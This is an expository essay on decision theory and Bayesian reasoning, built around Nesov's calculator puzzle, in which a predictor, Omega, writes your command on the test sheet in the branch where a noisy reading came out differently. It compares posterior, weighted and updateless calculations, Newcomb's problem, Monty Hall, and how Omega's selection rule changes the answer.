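# Believing one thing and commanding another: what a noisy reading tells you to do in branches where it came out differently

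## Beliefs, plans, noisy instruments and predictors

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know all the facts, and epistemology studies what it should believe. In daily life the two fit together fairly easily, because you find out what you can, adjust your beliefs, and act on them. They are harder to fit together in a thought experiment from 2011, where people who accept the same facts about an instrument and trust it equally give opposite answers about what to do with its result.

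You shake a coin in a closed box and check it with a scanner that is right 99% of the time. The scanner reads "heads". A trustworthy predictor then asks you to consider the situation in which the coin lies just as it does now but the scanner showed "tails". On your test paper in that situation, the predictor will answer the question of how the coin landed with whatever you tell it now. Should you have it write "heads"?

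The original version has a pocket calculator and a long formula in place of the scanner and the coin. The coin is the easier place to start. Standard probability theory assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, as Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out, and so it has no comfortable room for someone who half believes a piece of arithmetic. Nobody minds half believing that a coin landed heads. (A note on quotation marks, since a lot hangs on them: heads without the marks is how the coin lies, "heads" with them is what the scanner shows.)

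### What the reading does to your beliefs

The probabilities in the puzzle are degrees of belief, which philosophers also call credences. Rescorla (2024), in *Bayesianism*, distinguishes these from objective chances with the example of a coin biased to land heads 30% of the time. Mary wrongly believes the coin is fair, so her credence in heads is 50%. The coin in the box has already landed, so no chance remains, and your 50% describes your uncertainty about how it landed.

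Before you use the scanner, then, your credence in heads is 0.5. This is the prior. The scanner's reliability fixes two further numbers, the probability of the reading "heads" if the coin landed heads (0.99) and the probability of the same reading if the coin landed tails (0.01). Statisticians call these likelihoods. The word is a trap for newcomers, since a likelihood is the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis, and what you want is the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. That second quantity is the posterior. Bayes' theorem gets you from one to the other, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives a form of it that suits a case with two hypotheses. With a vertical bar for "given", it runs:

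P(heads | "heads") = P(heads) × P("heads" | heads) ÷ [P(heads) × P("heads" | heads) + P(tails) × P("heads" | tails)]

Putting in the numbers gives 0.5 × 0.99 ÷ (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01), which is 0.495 ÷ 0.5, or 0.99.

Nearly every argument about the puzzle is about which of the products in that sum to use. The coin can be heads or tails and the scanner can give two readings, so there are four joint cases.

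| | Scanner shows "heads" | Scanner shows "tails" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin landed heads | 0.495 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| Coin landed tails | 0.005 | 0.495 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

When you see "heads", you strike out the right-hand column and scale up what remains in the left until it adds to 1. The 0.495 becomes 0.99 and the 0.005 becomes 0.01. Bayesians call this conditionalizing. If you had seen "tails", the same procedure on the other column would have given you 0.01 for heads. Each reading comes up half the time, so the average of your two possible posteriors is 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5, which is the prior. Before you look, you can expect the scanner to change your probability for heads a lot, but not in any particular direction.

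The 0.99 in the answer is a different quantity from the scanner's reliability, though the two are equal here because the coin is fair. Rescorla's example is a blood test that errs 5% of the time in either direction, for a disease that 2.5% of people have. Of everyone who takes the test, 0.95 × 0.025 + 0.05 × 0.975, or about 7.25%, will test positive, and only about a third of those have the disease. Someone who concludes from a positive result that he is probably ill commits the base rate fallacy. Similarly, if the coin is loaded to land heads only once in a hundred throws, the probability of heads after a reading of "heads" is 0.0099 ÷ (0.0099 + 0.0099), or 0.5, even though the scanner is as reliable as before.

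The reading "heads" multiplies your odds on heads by the ratio of the two likelihoods, 0.99 to 0.01, or 99 to 1, whatever your prior odds. This takes you from even odds to 99 to 1, or from 1 to 99 to even odds. The 99% is the scanner's accuracy, and to get a belief about the coin you have to combine it with a prior and an assumption about how you came to see this reading. The assumption is harmless here because you pointed the scanner at the box yourself and would have looked at either result.

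A well-known argument for conditionalizing, which Rescorla reports, is that an agent with any other rule for changing its credences will accept a series of bets that together lose it money whatever happens. Critics have attacked the argument in several ways, including by questioning whether exposure to a sure loss shows irrationality. But for an ordinary test with an ordinary scanner, hardly anyone in the debate over the puzzle would give a credence other than 0.99.

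### Acts and policies

To turn credences into choices, you also need a measure of how good the outcomes are, called utility. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The standard advice is to choose an act with the highest expected utility. In the coin test, let a correct answer be worth 1 and a wrong one 0. The expected utility of writing an answer is then the probability that it is correct. After seeing "heads", this is 0.99 for writing heads and 0.01 for writing tails.

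That method evaluates an act using the credences you have when you act. You could instead choose a policy before using the scanner, meaning a rule that assigns an action to every observation you might make. With two possible readings and two possible answers, there are four policies, and the table of joint cases shows the value of each.

| Policy | Cases in which the answer is correct | Expected utility |
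|---|---|---|
| Write what the scanner shows | 0.495 + 0.495 | 0.99 |
| Write the opposite of what it shows | 0.005 + 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Write heads whatever it shows | 0.495 + 0.005 | 0.5 |
| Write tails whatever it shows | 0.005 + 0.495 | 0.5 |

The best policy is to copy the reading, and after the reading "heads" the best act is to write heads, as the policy prescribes. The two agree because what you write after a given reading affects your mark only if the scanner showed that reading. The value of a policy is therefore the sum of two separate parts, one for each reading, and you maximise the total by maximising each part on its own. So updateful choice (choosing the act that is best by the posterior) and updateless choice (choosing the policy that is best by the prior, then doing what it prescribes) lead to the same act here.

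The best overall plan can differ from the actions that look best after each observation when an action taken after one observation affects what happens after another. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with a card game. Alice draws a card that is High or Low with equal probability, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is High, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob's own penalties give him an incentive to state his honest opinion. He is good at reasoning about Alice, but he sits in another room and can't see her face.

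Suppose Alice draws Low. If she shows the card, Bob states 0 and she loses nothing. If she hides it, and would also have hidden a High card, Bob can only state one half, and she loses 25 cents. Once she has seen the card, showing it looks better by 25 cents. Before the draw, though, a policy of showing Low cards looks worse. Whenever she draws High, Bob infers it from her silence and states 1, and she loses a dollar. That policy loses her 50 cents on average, while never showing a card loses her 25 cents every time.

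So the better policy includes an act that looks like a waste of money when Alice performs it. Someone who judges by the posterior can say that she has a Low card, that the lost dollar belongs to a draw that did not happen, and that nothing she does now will make it happen. Someone who judges by the prior can reply that Bob's estimate depends on what sort of player she is, and that a player who shows her Low cards loses 50 cents on average. Neither has made an arithmetic mistake, and I don't think more arithmetic would settle their disagreement.

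### Predictors and Newcomb's problem

Bob is a mild version of the predictor, a common figure in this literature. A predictor is someone or something that can work out what you would do in a given situation and acts on the result. In ordinary life, the consequences of what you *would* do are real but less clear-cut. Demski and Garrabrant mention an applicant for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character and wants nobody who would steal if he thought he could get away with it. What the applicant would do on some future night affects his chances in the interview, although he has stolen nothing. Philosophers sharpen such cases by making the judge infallible or nearly so, which removes the question of whether you might fool him and leaves only the question of principle.

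A predictor can work by ordinary means. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) suppose that it builds a model of the agent and observes what the model does. They compare the agent and the model to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither calculator influences the other, but anyone who sees 7336 on one can be fairly sure that the other shows the same number. If the model is imperfect, its behavior is still correlated with the agent's, but less strongly.

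The best-known case with a predictor is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if she expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected you to take both. Evidential decision theory, which weighs outcomes by how probable they are given that you perform the act, favours taking only the opaque box, because people who do so nearly always find the million. Their expected payoff is $990,000, against $11,000 for taking both. Causal decision theory, which weighs outcomes by what the act would bring about, favours taking both, because the contents are already fixed and the two boxes together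 hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone in either case. Horwich (1985), in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*, frames the issue as whether we should act only for the sake of what we might bring about, or whether a high correlation between the act and something desirable is motive enough.

The difference between act and policy appears here too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a causal decision theorist can grant that it is rational to develop a disposition to take one box before the prediction is made, because the disposition will prompt the prediction that fills the box. She can still hold that taking one box is irrational once the boxes are on the table, because on her view it can be rational to acquire a disposition even if the act it leads to is irrational. Her opponents find this hard to accept, for much the same reason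 that keeping the Low card hidden makes sense to them.

Newcomb's problem and the scanner puzzle both use a 99% figure, so it is easy to carry wrong assumptions from one to the other. The figure is the predictor's accuracy in Newcomb's problem but the instrument's accuracy in the scanner puzzle, where the predictor, Omega, makes no mistakes. Omega is a stock character that Vladimir Nesov, who set the scanner puzzle in 2011, had already used in *Counterfactual Mugging*. There, Omega is perfectly honest and can work out what you would do in a case that never arises.

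### Branches

In the table of joint cases, the left-hand column contains every possible world in which the scanner shows "heads", some with the coin lying heads and some with it lying tails. The right-hand column contains every world in which it shows "tails". Each column is a branch, which is the set of possible worlds in which a given reading occurs. Once you see "heads", you know which branch you are in, and the other is counterfactual for you. This definition works just as well if only one world exists and the others are ways things might have gone, though some people picture the branches as parallel worlds split apart by a quantum event, and the scanner's errors could come from such an event.

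A branch specifies less than a world does. If you know that the scanner showed "tails", you know the column but not the row, which is how the coin landed. The two cells in that column have very different probabilities, 0.005 and 0.495. The predictor's question adds that the coin lies the same way in the other branch as in yours, but you don't know for certain which way that is.

Thinking about such a branch takes a less familiar kind of "what if". When you deliberate, you normally imagine taking different actions in your actual circumstances and ask what would follow. Demski and Garrabrant call these action counterfactuals. In an observation counterfactual, their other term, you imagine what the world would be like had you observed something else, as Alice does when she holds a Low card and thinks about the High one. The scanner puzzle requires both at once, because you compare two commands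 you might give and trace the effects of each in circumstances where you saw a different reading.

Your command can have effects in a branch you aren't in without anything travelling between the branches. Suppose the scanner shows "tails". Omega works out what you would have told it had the scanner shown "heads", and writes that on the sheet. This all happens inside the "tails" branch, and it depends on you only in the way that the second calculator's display depends on the sum it shares with the first. The command is part of your policy for "heads", but it earns or loses the mark in worlds where the scanner shows "tails". The best act and the best policy therefore need not agree, as they had to in the ordinary test, where each answer counted only in the branch in which you gave it.

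## The calculator and the scanner, worked through

### Nesov's calculator

Nesov's original version takes place during a test. One question is "Is Q an even number?", where Q is a long formula that works out to some natural number. You have no reason to expect an even result more than an odd one, and the formula is too complicated for you to work out its parity yourself. But you have an old calculator that displays whether a formula's result is even or odd, and it is right 99% of the time. Its errors are random, so for any given formula it will probably be right but could be wrong. You type in Q, the display shows "even", and you write "even" on your test sheet.

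Then Omega appears and asks you to consider the situation in which you typed in the same formula on the same occasion and the display showed "odd". Nothing differs between the two situations except the display and whatever follows from it. Omega will write the final answer on the test sheet in that other situation, and it will write what you tell it to. Your other self, who is looking at "odd", is taking the test too, but Omega ignores her answer. Should you tell it to write "even"? (As with the coin, Even and Odd without quotation marks are the true parity of Q. Commands have the marks, as readings do.)

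Early readers disagreed about what Nesov was asking, so he clarified several points. The formula is the same in both branches, so its parity is the same too. Omega writes whatever answer you command, whether or not it is correct. One reader assumed that Omega would write the correct answer, which would leave you with nothing to decide. Omega changes the sheet in every possible world where the display shows "odd" after you type in Q, so the command applies to that whole branch.

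Omega's behaviour took longer to establish. It always appears, whether the side is "even" or "odd". On the "even" side, it asks you for a command. On the "odd" side, it works out what you would have commanded had you seen "even", and writes that on the sheet without asking anyone. Nesov remarked that a janitor could ask you just as easily on the "even" side, because the asker only has to describe the arrangement truthfully. Omega needs its power of prediction only on the "odd" side.

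### McAllister's coin

Tyrrell McAllister asked in the comments whether the calculator puzzle differed in any important way from a "less mathy" one with a coin in a box and a scanner whose errors are random, like the calculator's. Nesov replied that he saw no relevant difference, and that you could put the formula Q in the box instead of a coin and count a person typing it into a calculator as part of the scanner. McAllister said his intuitions about the two cases also agreed. Nesov had chosen a formula so that he could extend the puzzle to a case where a proof replaces the calculator, and compare what you learn from a display with what you learn by reasoning.

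The coin lies the same way in both worlds, but the scanner reads heads in yours and tails in the other, so it is right in only one of them. It is right in yours if the coin lies heads, and in the other if the coin lies tails. As one commenter pointed out to McAllister, the fact that the coin landed the same way in both worlds doesn't show that the other world is the rare one in which the scanner made a mistake. You also need the premise that the coin landed heads, and your only evidence for that is your own reading.

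### Three ways to do the sum

In the calculator example, if you command "even", the sheet in the branch where the display shows "odd" is correct only in worlds where Q is Even, and if you command "odd", it is correct only in worlds where Q is Odd. There are at least three ways to weigh these worlds against each other, and they give three different results for the same 99% calculator.

| Calculation | Weight for "even" | Weight for "odd" | Result |
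|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior alone | 0.99 | 0.01 | Command "even" |
| Posterior × chance of an "odd" reading | 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 | 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 | Tie |
| Prior × chance of an "odd" reading | 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 | 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495 | Command "odd" |

Many people first answer from the posterior alone. You are 99% sure that Q is even, and Q is the same formula in the other branch, so "even" is very probably the right answer there too. On this view, the calculator in the other branch most likely made a mistake, and Omega is giving you the chance to correct it. One commenter made this argument, said it seemed easy, and asked what was missing.

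It leaves out how many worlds your command can affect, which are only those where the display shows "odd". If Q is Even, that happens in 1% of worlds, and if Q is Odd, in 99%. The weighted posterior takes this into account while keeping your belief that Q is probably Even. Writing "even" has a 99% chance of improving things in 1% of worlds and a 1% chance of making them worse in 99% of worlds, so the two options come out equal. Another commenter described the choice in these terms and broke the tie by being risk averse. The commenter preferred being wrong in a small fraction of worlds to running an equally small risk of being wrong in all of them, and so thought Omega should write "odd". Nesov answered that attitudes to risk can't affect which solution is correct, and his own calculation, which uses the prior, doesn't produce a tie.

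The prior calculation uses the table of joint cases as it stood before you typed anything, without updating on the reading "even". The two cells in which the display shows "odd" have probabilities 0.005 and 0.495, so "odd" is the better command by 99 to 1.

The three calculations also differ in which readings they use to update the odds, which start at 1 to 1. The posterior alone uses only the "even" that you saw, which moves the odds to 99 to 1 on Even. The prior calculation uses only the "odd" on the other display, which moves them to 99 to 1 on Odd. The weighted posterior uses both readings, which cancel because they are equally reliable, so the odds stay at 1 to 1. The result is a tie only because the prior odds were 1 to 1. If you had started at 3 to 1 on Even, the weighted posterior would have favored commanding "even" by 3 to 1.

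The commenter shokwave considered this cancelling and tentatively rejected it, because it makes the puzzle look like a case in which you type in the formula twice and get "even" and then "odd", which would give you two observations. In the puzzle you have only one. Omega's description of the other branch doesn't amount to a second, since the display shows "odd" in some worlds whichever parity Q has. A defender of the weighted posterior can reasonably reply that the factors of 0.01 and 0.99 measure how many worlds your command will affect if Q is Even and if it is Odd, and are not evidence about Q. You can care about how many worlds you affect without claiming a second observation.

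### The success rates

McAllister calculated the overall probability that the sheet ends up correct across both branches. In the "even" branch you write "even" yourself, which contributes 0.495 whatever you tell Omega. In the "odd" branch, commanding "even" adds 0.005, for a total of 0.50, while commanding "odd" adds 0.495, for a total of 0.99.

McAllister first reached these figures by imagining a hundred worlds that share the same Q, with a working calculator in 99 of them and a faulty one in the other. Suppose the command is to copy your answer onto the sheets in worlds with the opposite reading. All hundred sheets are then right if Omega asks its question in a world with a working calculator, and all hundred are wrong if it asks in the world with the faulty one. He gave these two possibilities equal probability, so on average 50 sheets are right. If the command is instead to write the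 opposite of your answer on those sheets, every sheet agrees with its own calculator, so 99 are right wherever Omega asks.

Nesov questioned the equal probabilities, pointing out that Omega asks only in worlds where the display shows "even", and that the calculator is right in 99% of those. McAllister answered that they were talking about different kinds of probability. The 99% is the share of worlds that have a working calculator. Q has the same parity in all hundred worlds, and the probability of one half expresses your ignorance about which parity that is. If Q is Even, Omega asks in the worlds with working calculators, and if Q is Odd, it asks in the world with the faulty one, so these two cases are equally likely. He then reworked the problem in what he took to be Nesov's terms and found that this only rearranged the same quantities.

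Nesov accepted that McAllister's numbers seemed fine, and both men thought the right command was "odd". Their exchange centred on whether to calculate from inside the "even" branch or from outside it. Someone in that branch can correctly say that the calculator is right in 99% of worlds like this one, while someone assessing the plan from outside gives Even and Odd equal weight. The 99% and the equal weights come from the same table of joint cases.

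A different reader calculated a success rate of 0.5 for several strategies under Nesov's rule and asked whether any strategy could do better. The reader had assumed that writing "even" on your own sheet would lead Omega to write "even" on the other one. If the two sheets have to match, 0.5 is the limit, because you give the same answer to the same question whatever the display shows. But under Nesov's rule you can write "even" yourself and tell Omega to write "odd", which scores 0.99.

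### Two calculators of different quality

When both instruments are equally reliable, it is hard to tell how much each calculation depends on the instrument you used and how much on the one in the other branch. So suppose a drawer holds two calculators and you take one at random. Yours has reliability r₁ and shows "even". Omega asks about the worlds in which you took the other one, with reliability r₂, and it showed "odd". The chance of picking each calculator is one half, which cancels because it multiplies both sides of every comparison.

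With equal prior odds, the posterior alone compares r₁ with 1 − r₁, and gives "even" whenever your calculator is better than a coin toss. The weighted posterior compares r₁(1 − r₂) with (1 − r₁)r₂. The r₁r₂ terms cancel, leaving a comparison of r₁ with r₂, so it gives "even" if your calculator is more reliable and "odd" if the other one is. The prior calculation compares ½(1 − r₂) with ½r₂. It leaves out your own calculator, and gives "odd" whenever r₂ is above one half.

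| Your calculator (r₁) | The other one (r₂) | Posterior alone | Weighted posterior | Prior calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | "even", 99 to 1 | tie | "odd", 99 to 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | "even", 9 to 1 | "odd", 11 to 1 | "odd", 99 to 1 |
| 0.999 | 0.9 | "even", 999 to 1 | "even", 111 to 1 | "odd", 9 to 1 |

The last row is uncomfortable for anyone who likes the prior calculation, because the calculation tells you to go by the other branch's mediocre instrument even though you have used an excellent one. In a more extreme case, the calculator in your hand errs once in a million uses and the one in the drawer is right 51% of the time. You are all but certain that Q is Even, and the prior calculation still tells you to command "odd". Its defender can reply that over a long run of tests with different formulas, people with this policy get slightly more answers right, because when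 the bad calculator shows "odd" the answer is Odd 51% of the time. The gain is real but only half a percentage point over all tests, and to get it you have to give up acting on something you have almost no doubt about.

The prior calculation doesn't always amount to copying the other display, though. If p is your prior probability for Even, it compares p(1 − r₂) with (1 − p)r₂, and gives "odd" only when r₂ is greater than p. Suppose the form of Q had made you 99.9% sure that it was Even before you touched the calculator. As in the blood test, the base rate matters, and a reading of "odd" from a 99% calculator would not have been enough to change your mind. The right command is "even", by 0.00999 to 0.00099.

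### What each part of the set-up does

One reader noticed that the effect hardly seems to need an unreliable calculator, and in a sense that is right. With a perfect calculator, the prior calculation gives 0 for "even" and 0.5 for "odd", so the case for "odd" is even stronger. But once a perfect calculator shows "even", you know that no world with the same Q has a display showing "odd". The weighted posterior gives zero on both sides, and you could reasonably tell Omega that no world fits its question. With a small error rate, you can't make that objection, because whatever the parity of Q, there are worlds that match yours up to the display and then differ. If the calculator is right only half the time, you learn nothing from the display and all three calculations give a tie.

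Suppose instead that the mistakes come from a bug. The calculator is always wrong about 1% of formulas and always right about the rest, and you don't know which are which. The table of joint cases contains the same four numbers as before, so the posterior and the prior calculation don't change. But the weighted posterior relied on the display showing "odd" in some share of the worlds that have your formula and your calculator. That share is now zero, because the display shows "even" for Q in your world and so shows it in all of them. To get "odd" you would have to change the parity of Q or the workings of the machine. A commenter suggested that you should say "even" if Omega changes only the display and "odd" if it fixes an error inside the calculator. Random errors let Nesov avoid this choice, because the same machine can give a different result for the same formula by chance.

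If Omega couldn't predict you, nobody on the "odd" side would know what you would have commanded, and your words would have no effect on any sheet. Someone in the thread asked why he should care what Omega writes in a situation that didn't happen, and without prediction there is no good reason to care. You could get the same effect without a predictor if, before typing in the formula, you handed a friend an envelope telling her what to write if the display shows "odd". Hardly anyone would put "even" in the envelope. Omega in effect lets you fill the envelope after seeing "even", when you have an opinion about Q that you lacked before.

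Omega's prediction can be imperfect. If Omega gets your command right with probability q and otherwise writes the opposite, then by the prior calculation, commanding "odd" is better than commanding "even" by 0.49 × (2q − 1). The difference is 0.49 for an infallible Omega and is positive as long as Omega does better than guessing (q > 1/2).

If Omega let your counterfactual self's answer stand, she would copy her display and be right 99% of the time. You can't improve on that by deciding for her. The best you can do over both branches is 0.99, which is what the two of you would have scored without Omega. Commanding "odd" restores the answer she would have given. The commenter who broke the tie by risk aversion saw this too, and would have preferred to leave the decision to her, which should have had the same effect and felt better.

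### First answers, and what Nesov wanted to know

Some commenters in the thread went with the posterior and said "even", while others said "odd", one of them by rereading the problem with the two words swapped. A third group thought the chances were fifty-fifty, or said that they couldn't answer until they knew more about Omega. One commenter reasoned that your decision has a 99% chance of mattering if Q is Odd and a 1% chance if it isn't, and concluded that being told "even" is evidence for Odd. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the percentages describe where the command has most effect and don't change your evidence about Q.

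A few people changed their minds in public. Nisan argued that the calculator in the other branch was as likely to be right as wrong, then added a note saying that this was a mistake that came from not thinking updatelessly, and that the puzzle was like Newcomb's problem. Shokwave chose "odd" with 99% confidence, then wondered in an edit whether Omega's description should count as a second observation, which would make the command a coin toss. Later, shokwave defended "odd" by imagining that Fermi and von Neumann had worked out the parity long ago and locked it in a safe. If you see "even", you want Omega to write "even" in the other case, and if you see "odd", the same reasoning makes you want it to write "odd". Each case is the other's counterfactual, so each self would overrule the other, and shokwave asked where the contradiction came from. Even Nesov had trouble at one point, and apologised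 for several contradictory replies that he had posted and deleted.

All this comes from one discussion on an internet forum, among people who chose to join in, and some of them were answering different questions because the set-up was still changing. We therefore can't tell from it how common any of the answers is. It does suggest that "even" is a tempting answer, since people who were quite capable of doing the arithmetic felt drawn to it.

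Nesov's interest was in that pull. He thought the answer was plainly "odd" and called finding it an exercise. Updateless analysis reaches that answer quickly by treating what you learn from the display only as a reason to bet a certain way, but he didn't think this accounted for the experience of looking at a calculator and coming to know something. He called knowledge gained this way observational, and contrasted it with logical knowledge, which you get by thinking. You rely on observational knowledge constantly and it works well, yet it seems to fail when Omega asks about the other branch. He wanted to know why, and whether logical knowledge could fail in the same way.

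Many of his readers were still unsure how Omega had come to ask about that branch. One commenter, replying to shokwave, suggested that this might be the central question. Nesov agreed that the answer depended on it, but since he hadn't specified it, he told the commenter to assume uncertainty, for example that Omega always appears when you see "even" and had pasta for breakfast.

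## How the predictor comes to ask

MC_Escherichia asked whether the central issue was how Omega chooses its question, and other commenters raised related points. cousin_it suspected that the question was confusing because it conflated several counterfactual worlds, and asked exactly where Omega's world departs from the actual one. wedrifid thought that you can't use your knowledge in the other branch because you don't know how Omega selected that branch. Omega could have picked a branch where your knowledge was usable, most obviously by telling you so, but you can't infer how likely that was from the calculator's 99% accuracy.

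Scott Alexander made a similar point with simpler arithmetic. You believe that 2 + 2 = 4, but allow a tiny chance that a powerful trickster has fooled you. Omega tells you that in an alternate reality you believe, just as firmly, that 2 + 2 = 3. To decide whether this should shake your belief, Alexander would ask Omega how it chooses when to visit and which reality to report. If it visits you in every reality and always picks another where you believe something different, you were bound to hear a report like this one, and you learn nothing from it. If it picked the other reality without regard to what you believe there, you have learned that your arithmetic fails more often than you thought.

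On this view, the calculator puzzle has no answer until someone specifies the selection rule, which determines where Omega asks its question and which branches the answer affects.

### Why it matters how you came to be told

The standard illustration is the Monty Hall problem. A car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the other two. You pick door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, always opens another door with a goat behind it and lets you switch. Suppose he opens door 3. If the car is behind door 2, he had to open door 3, but if it is behind door 1, he could have opened either door 2 or door 3. If he chooses between them by tossing a coin, the probability that the car is behind door 2 and he opens door 3 is 1/3 × 1, while the probability that it is behind door 1 and he opens door 3 is 1/3 × 1/2. Door 2 is therefore twice as likely as door 1, and switching wins two times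 in three. Eliminating door 3 and giving the remaining doors a probability of one half each ignores how the host chose which door to open.

Suppose the host has forgotten where the car is, opens door 3 at random, and happens to reveal a goat. Both products are then 1/3 × 1/2, so switching gains you nothing, even though you saw the same door open on a goat and only the host's rule was different.

In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern (2003) worked out when you can safely ignore the rule. They distinguish a naive space, which lists only the ways the world might be (here, where the car might be), from a sophisticated space, which also lists what you might be told in each case. Conditioning in the sophisticated space takes the rule into account. Conditioning in the naive space gives the same probabilities only if a condition called coarsening at random holds: whatever you are told,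 you must have been equally likely to be told it in every world where it is true. A host who knows where the car is can't meet this condition, however he chooses a door when the car is behind door 1. He always opens door 3 when the car is behind door 2, and door 2 when it is behind door 3. To meet the condition, he would also have to open each of those doors every time the car is behind door 1, but he opens only one.

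The condition always holds if only one of the things you might be told is true in any world. Grünwald and Halpern found that it otherwise holds rather rarely. The calculator's readings don't overlap, because no world has both "even" and "odd" on the display, so when you see "even" you can strike out the "odd" column of the table of joint cases and be 99% sure that Q is Even. Omega, however, could ask you to consider a branch with the opposite reading in many different worlds and for many different reasons, so what you learn from being asked depends on how likely it was to ask you in each of them.

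### Working through the rules

Nesov clarified that Omega asks on the "even" side and writes on the "odd" side. Under this rule, commanding "odd" succeeds 99% of the time, and commanding "even" succeeds 50% of the time. The commenter prase at first thought the arrangement was symmetrical, with Omega asking no matter what the display shows and each self controlling the other's test sheet, and listed four policies for this version.

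| What you command | What each sheet ends up with | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| What your own display shows | The opposite of the display in that branch | 0.01 |
| The opposite of what your display shows | The same as the display in that branch | 0.99 |
| "even", whatever the display shows | "even" | 0.5 |
| "odd", whatever the display shows | "odd" | 0.5 |

Nesov called this an elegant variant. Anyone who trusts the posterior does worse in it than in his own version. You see "even", feel 99% sure, and have "even" written on the other sheet. Your counterpart sees "odd", feels just as sure, and has "odd" written on yours. Each of you believes you are correcting a mistake. These are the two selves that puzzled shokwave, each overruling the other. Their beliefs don't contradict each other, since each is a reasonable response to a different reading, but their commands together cut the success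 rate from 99% to 1%.

nshepperd looked at the puzzle from the position of someone who hasn't used the calculator yet, and considered different rules that Omega might be following. Suppose Omega knows the parity of Q and asks its question only where the reading is right. If Q is Even, it asks people who see "even", and if Q is Odd, it asks people who see "odd". Being asked is then proof that your calculator worked. You should have your own reading written in the other branch, and every sheet will be correct.

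In the reverse version, which prase mentioned, Omega appears only to people whose calculators have made a mistake. If Omega asks you, you know your reading is wrong and the other branch has the right one. You should therefore command the opposite of what you see and write that on your own sheet too.

FAWS, who argued with Nesov about this at length, had in mind a rule that favors neither answer. Suppose there are a hundred worlds with the same Q, and the calculator is right in 99 of them and wrong in one. Omega visits one at random and applies your command in every world with the opposite reading. If you command your own reading, there is a 99% chance that Omega visited a world with a correct display, so your command corrects the one wrong sheet and all hundred are right. There is a 1% chance that it visited the world with the mistake, so your command makes the other 99 sheets wrong too and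 none are right. On average, 99 sheets are right. If you leave the other worlds alone, exactly 99 sheets are right every time, which is the same average with no spread.

FAWS also described this as a game. An urn holds 99 white balls and one black one, and you want white balls. You may draw a ball at random and change every other ball to its colour, but you have to decide whether to do this before you draw. If you do, you will usually end up with a hundred white balls, but once in a hundred games you will have none.

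FAWS described another arrangement in which being asked does change what you should believe. Omega visits one world at random, picks another at random, and tells you what the calculator there showed. It could have agreed with yours, but it showed "odd". This is as informative as running the calculator twice. If Q is Even, the chance of getting "even" here and "odd" there is 0.99 × 0.01, and if Q is Odd, it is 0.01 × 0.99. The odds return to 1 to 1, so you have no reason to prefer either answer for your own sheet. But if Omega was always going to report a world that disagreed with yours, the second factor is 1 in both cases and the odds stay at 99 to 1. shokwave's worry about a second observation was therefore reasonable for FAWS's arrangement, but not for Nesov's.

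### One number for three of the rules

Three of these rules differ only in p, the probability, before anyone uses the calculator, that Omega asks in the branch with the right reading. You can follow one of two policies. You can impose the reading from the branch where Omega asks on the other branch, or you can let each sheet follow the reading in its own branch.

If you impose the reading, both branches get the same answer, so every sheet is right if the reading was right and wrong otherwise. This policy succeeds with probability p. If you leave each sheet to its own display, you succeed with probability r, the calculator's reliability. (As before, commanding the opposite of your own reading has the same effect as leaving the other sheet alone.) With even prior odds on the parity of Q, you should impose your reading only if p is greater than r.

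| Where Omega asks | p | How sure you should be of your reading if asked | Success if you impose it | Success if you leave the other branch alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only where the display shows "even" | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Only where the reading is right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| In one world picked at random | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Under Nesov's rule, p is the prior probability that Q is Even, because the reading in the "even" branch is right exactly when Q is Even. If Omega always asks where the reading is right, p is 1. If Omega visits a random world, its chance of finding a correct reading is the calculator's chance of being correct, so p equals r and the policies tie.

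You can think of p as the reliability of Omega's choice of where to ask. Suppose Omega has its own calculator, with reliability s, and asks its question in the branch that matches that calculator's reading. Then p equals s, and you should impose your reading if Omega's calculator is more reliable than yours. Under Nesov's rule, Omega always asks on the "even" side, so its choice of branch is no better a guide to the parity of Q than a coin toss. If Omega picks a world at random, its choice is as reliable as one reading from a calculator like yours.

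The comparison of p with r assumes that your command applies to all of the other branch. Suppose instead that Omega visits a random world and has your command written on only one sheet, in a world with the opposite reading. If you command your own reading, there is a 99% chance that you correct the one bad sheet and a 1% chance that you spoil one of 99 good sheets. This raises the average number of correct sheets from 99 to 99.98. You should therefore command "even" when you see "even", and the odds in favour of doing so are 99 to 1, which is the posterior alone.

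Each of the three calculations people did for Nesov's calculator is correct under some rule for when Omega asks and which sheets your command affects, so people who got different answers may have calculated correctly but assumed different rules. The posterior alone is correct if Omega visits a random world and your command affects a single sheet elsewhere. The weighted posterior is correct if Omega visits a random world and your command affects every sheet with the opposite reading. The prior calculation is correct if Omega always asks on the "even" side.

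### Why Nesov's rule is confusing

For two of the rules in the table, p equals the confidence you should have in your reading when you are asked, but under Nesov's rule, p is 0.5 and your confidence should be 0.99. Much of the confusion probably comes from treating "my reading is probably right" and "Omega probably asked in the branch with the right reading" as the same claim.

The right belief and the right command differ because the number of people Omega asks depends on the parity of Q. Suppose there are a hundred worlds where Q is Even and a hundred where it is Odd. Nesov's Omega asks everyone who sees "even", which is 99 people in the first hundred worlds and one person in the second. Of the hundred people it asks, 99 have a correct reading, so each is right to be 99% sure that Q is Even. But the 99 people with correct readings all command what goes on the same one sheet, while the one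 person with a wrong reading commands what goes on 99 sheets. If they all command "even", they correct one sheet and spoil 99.

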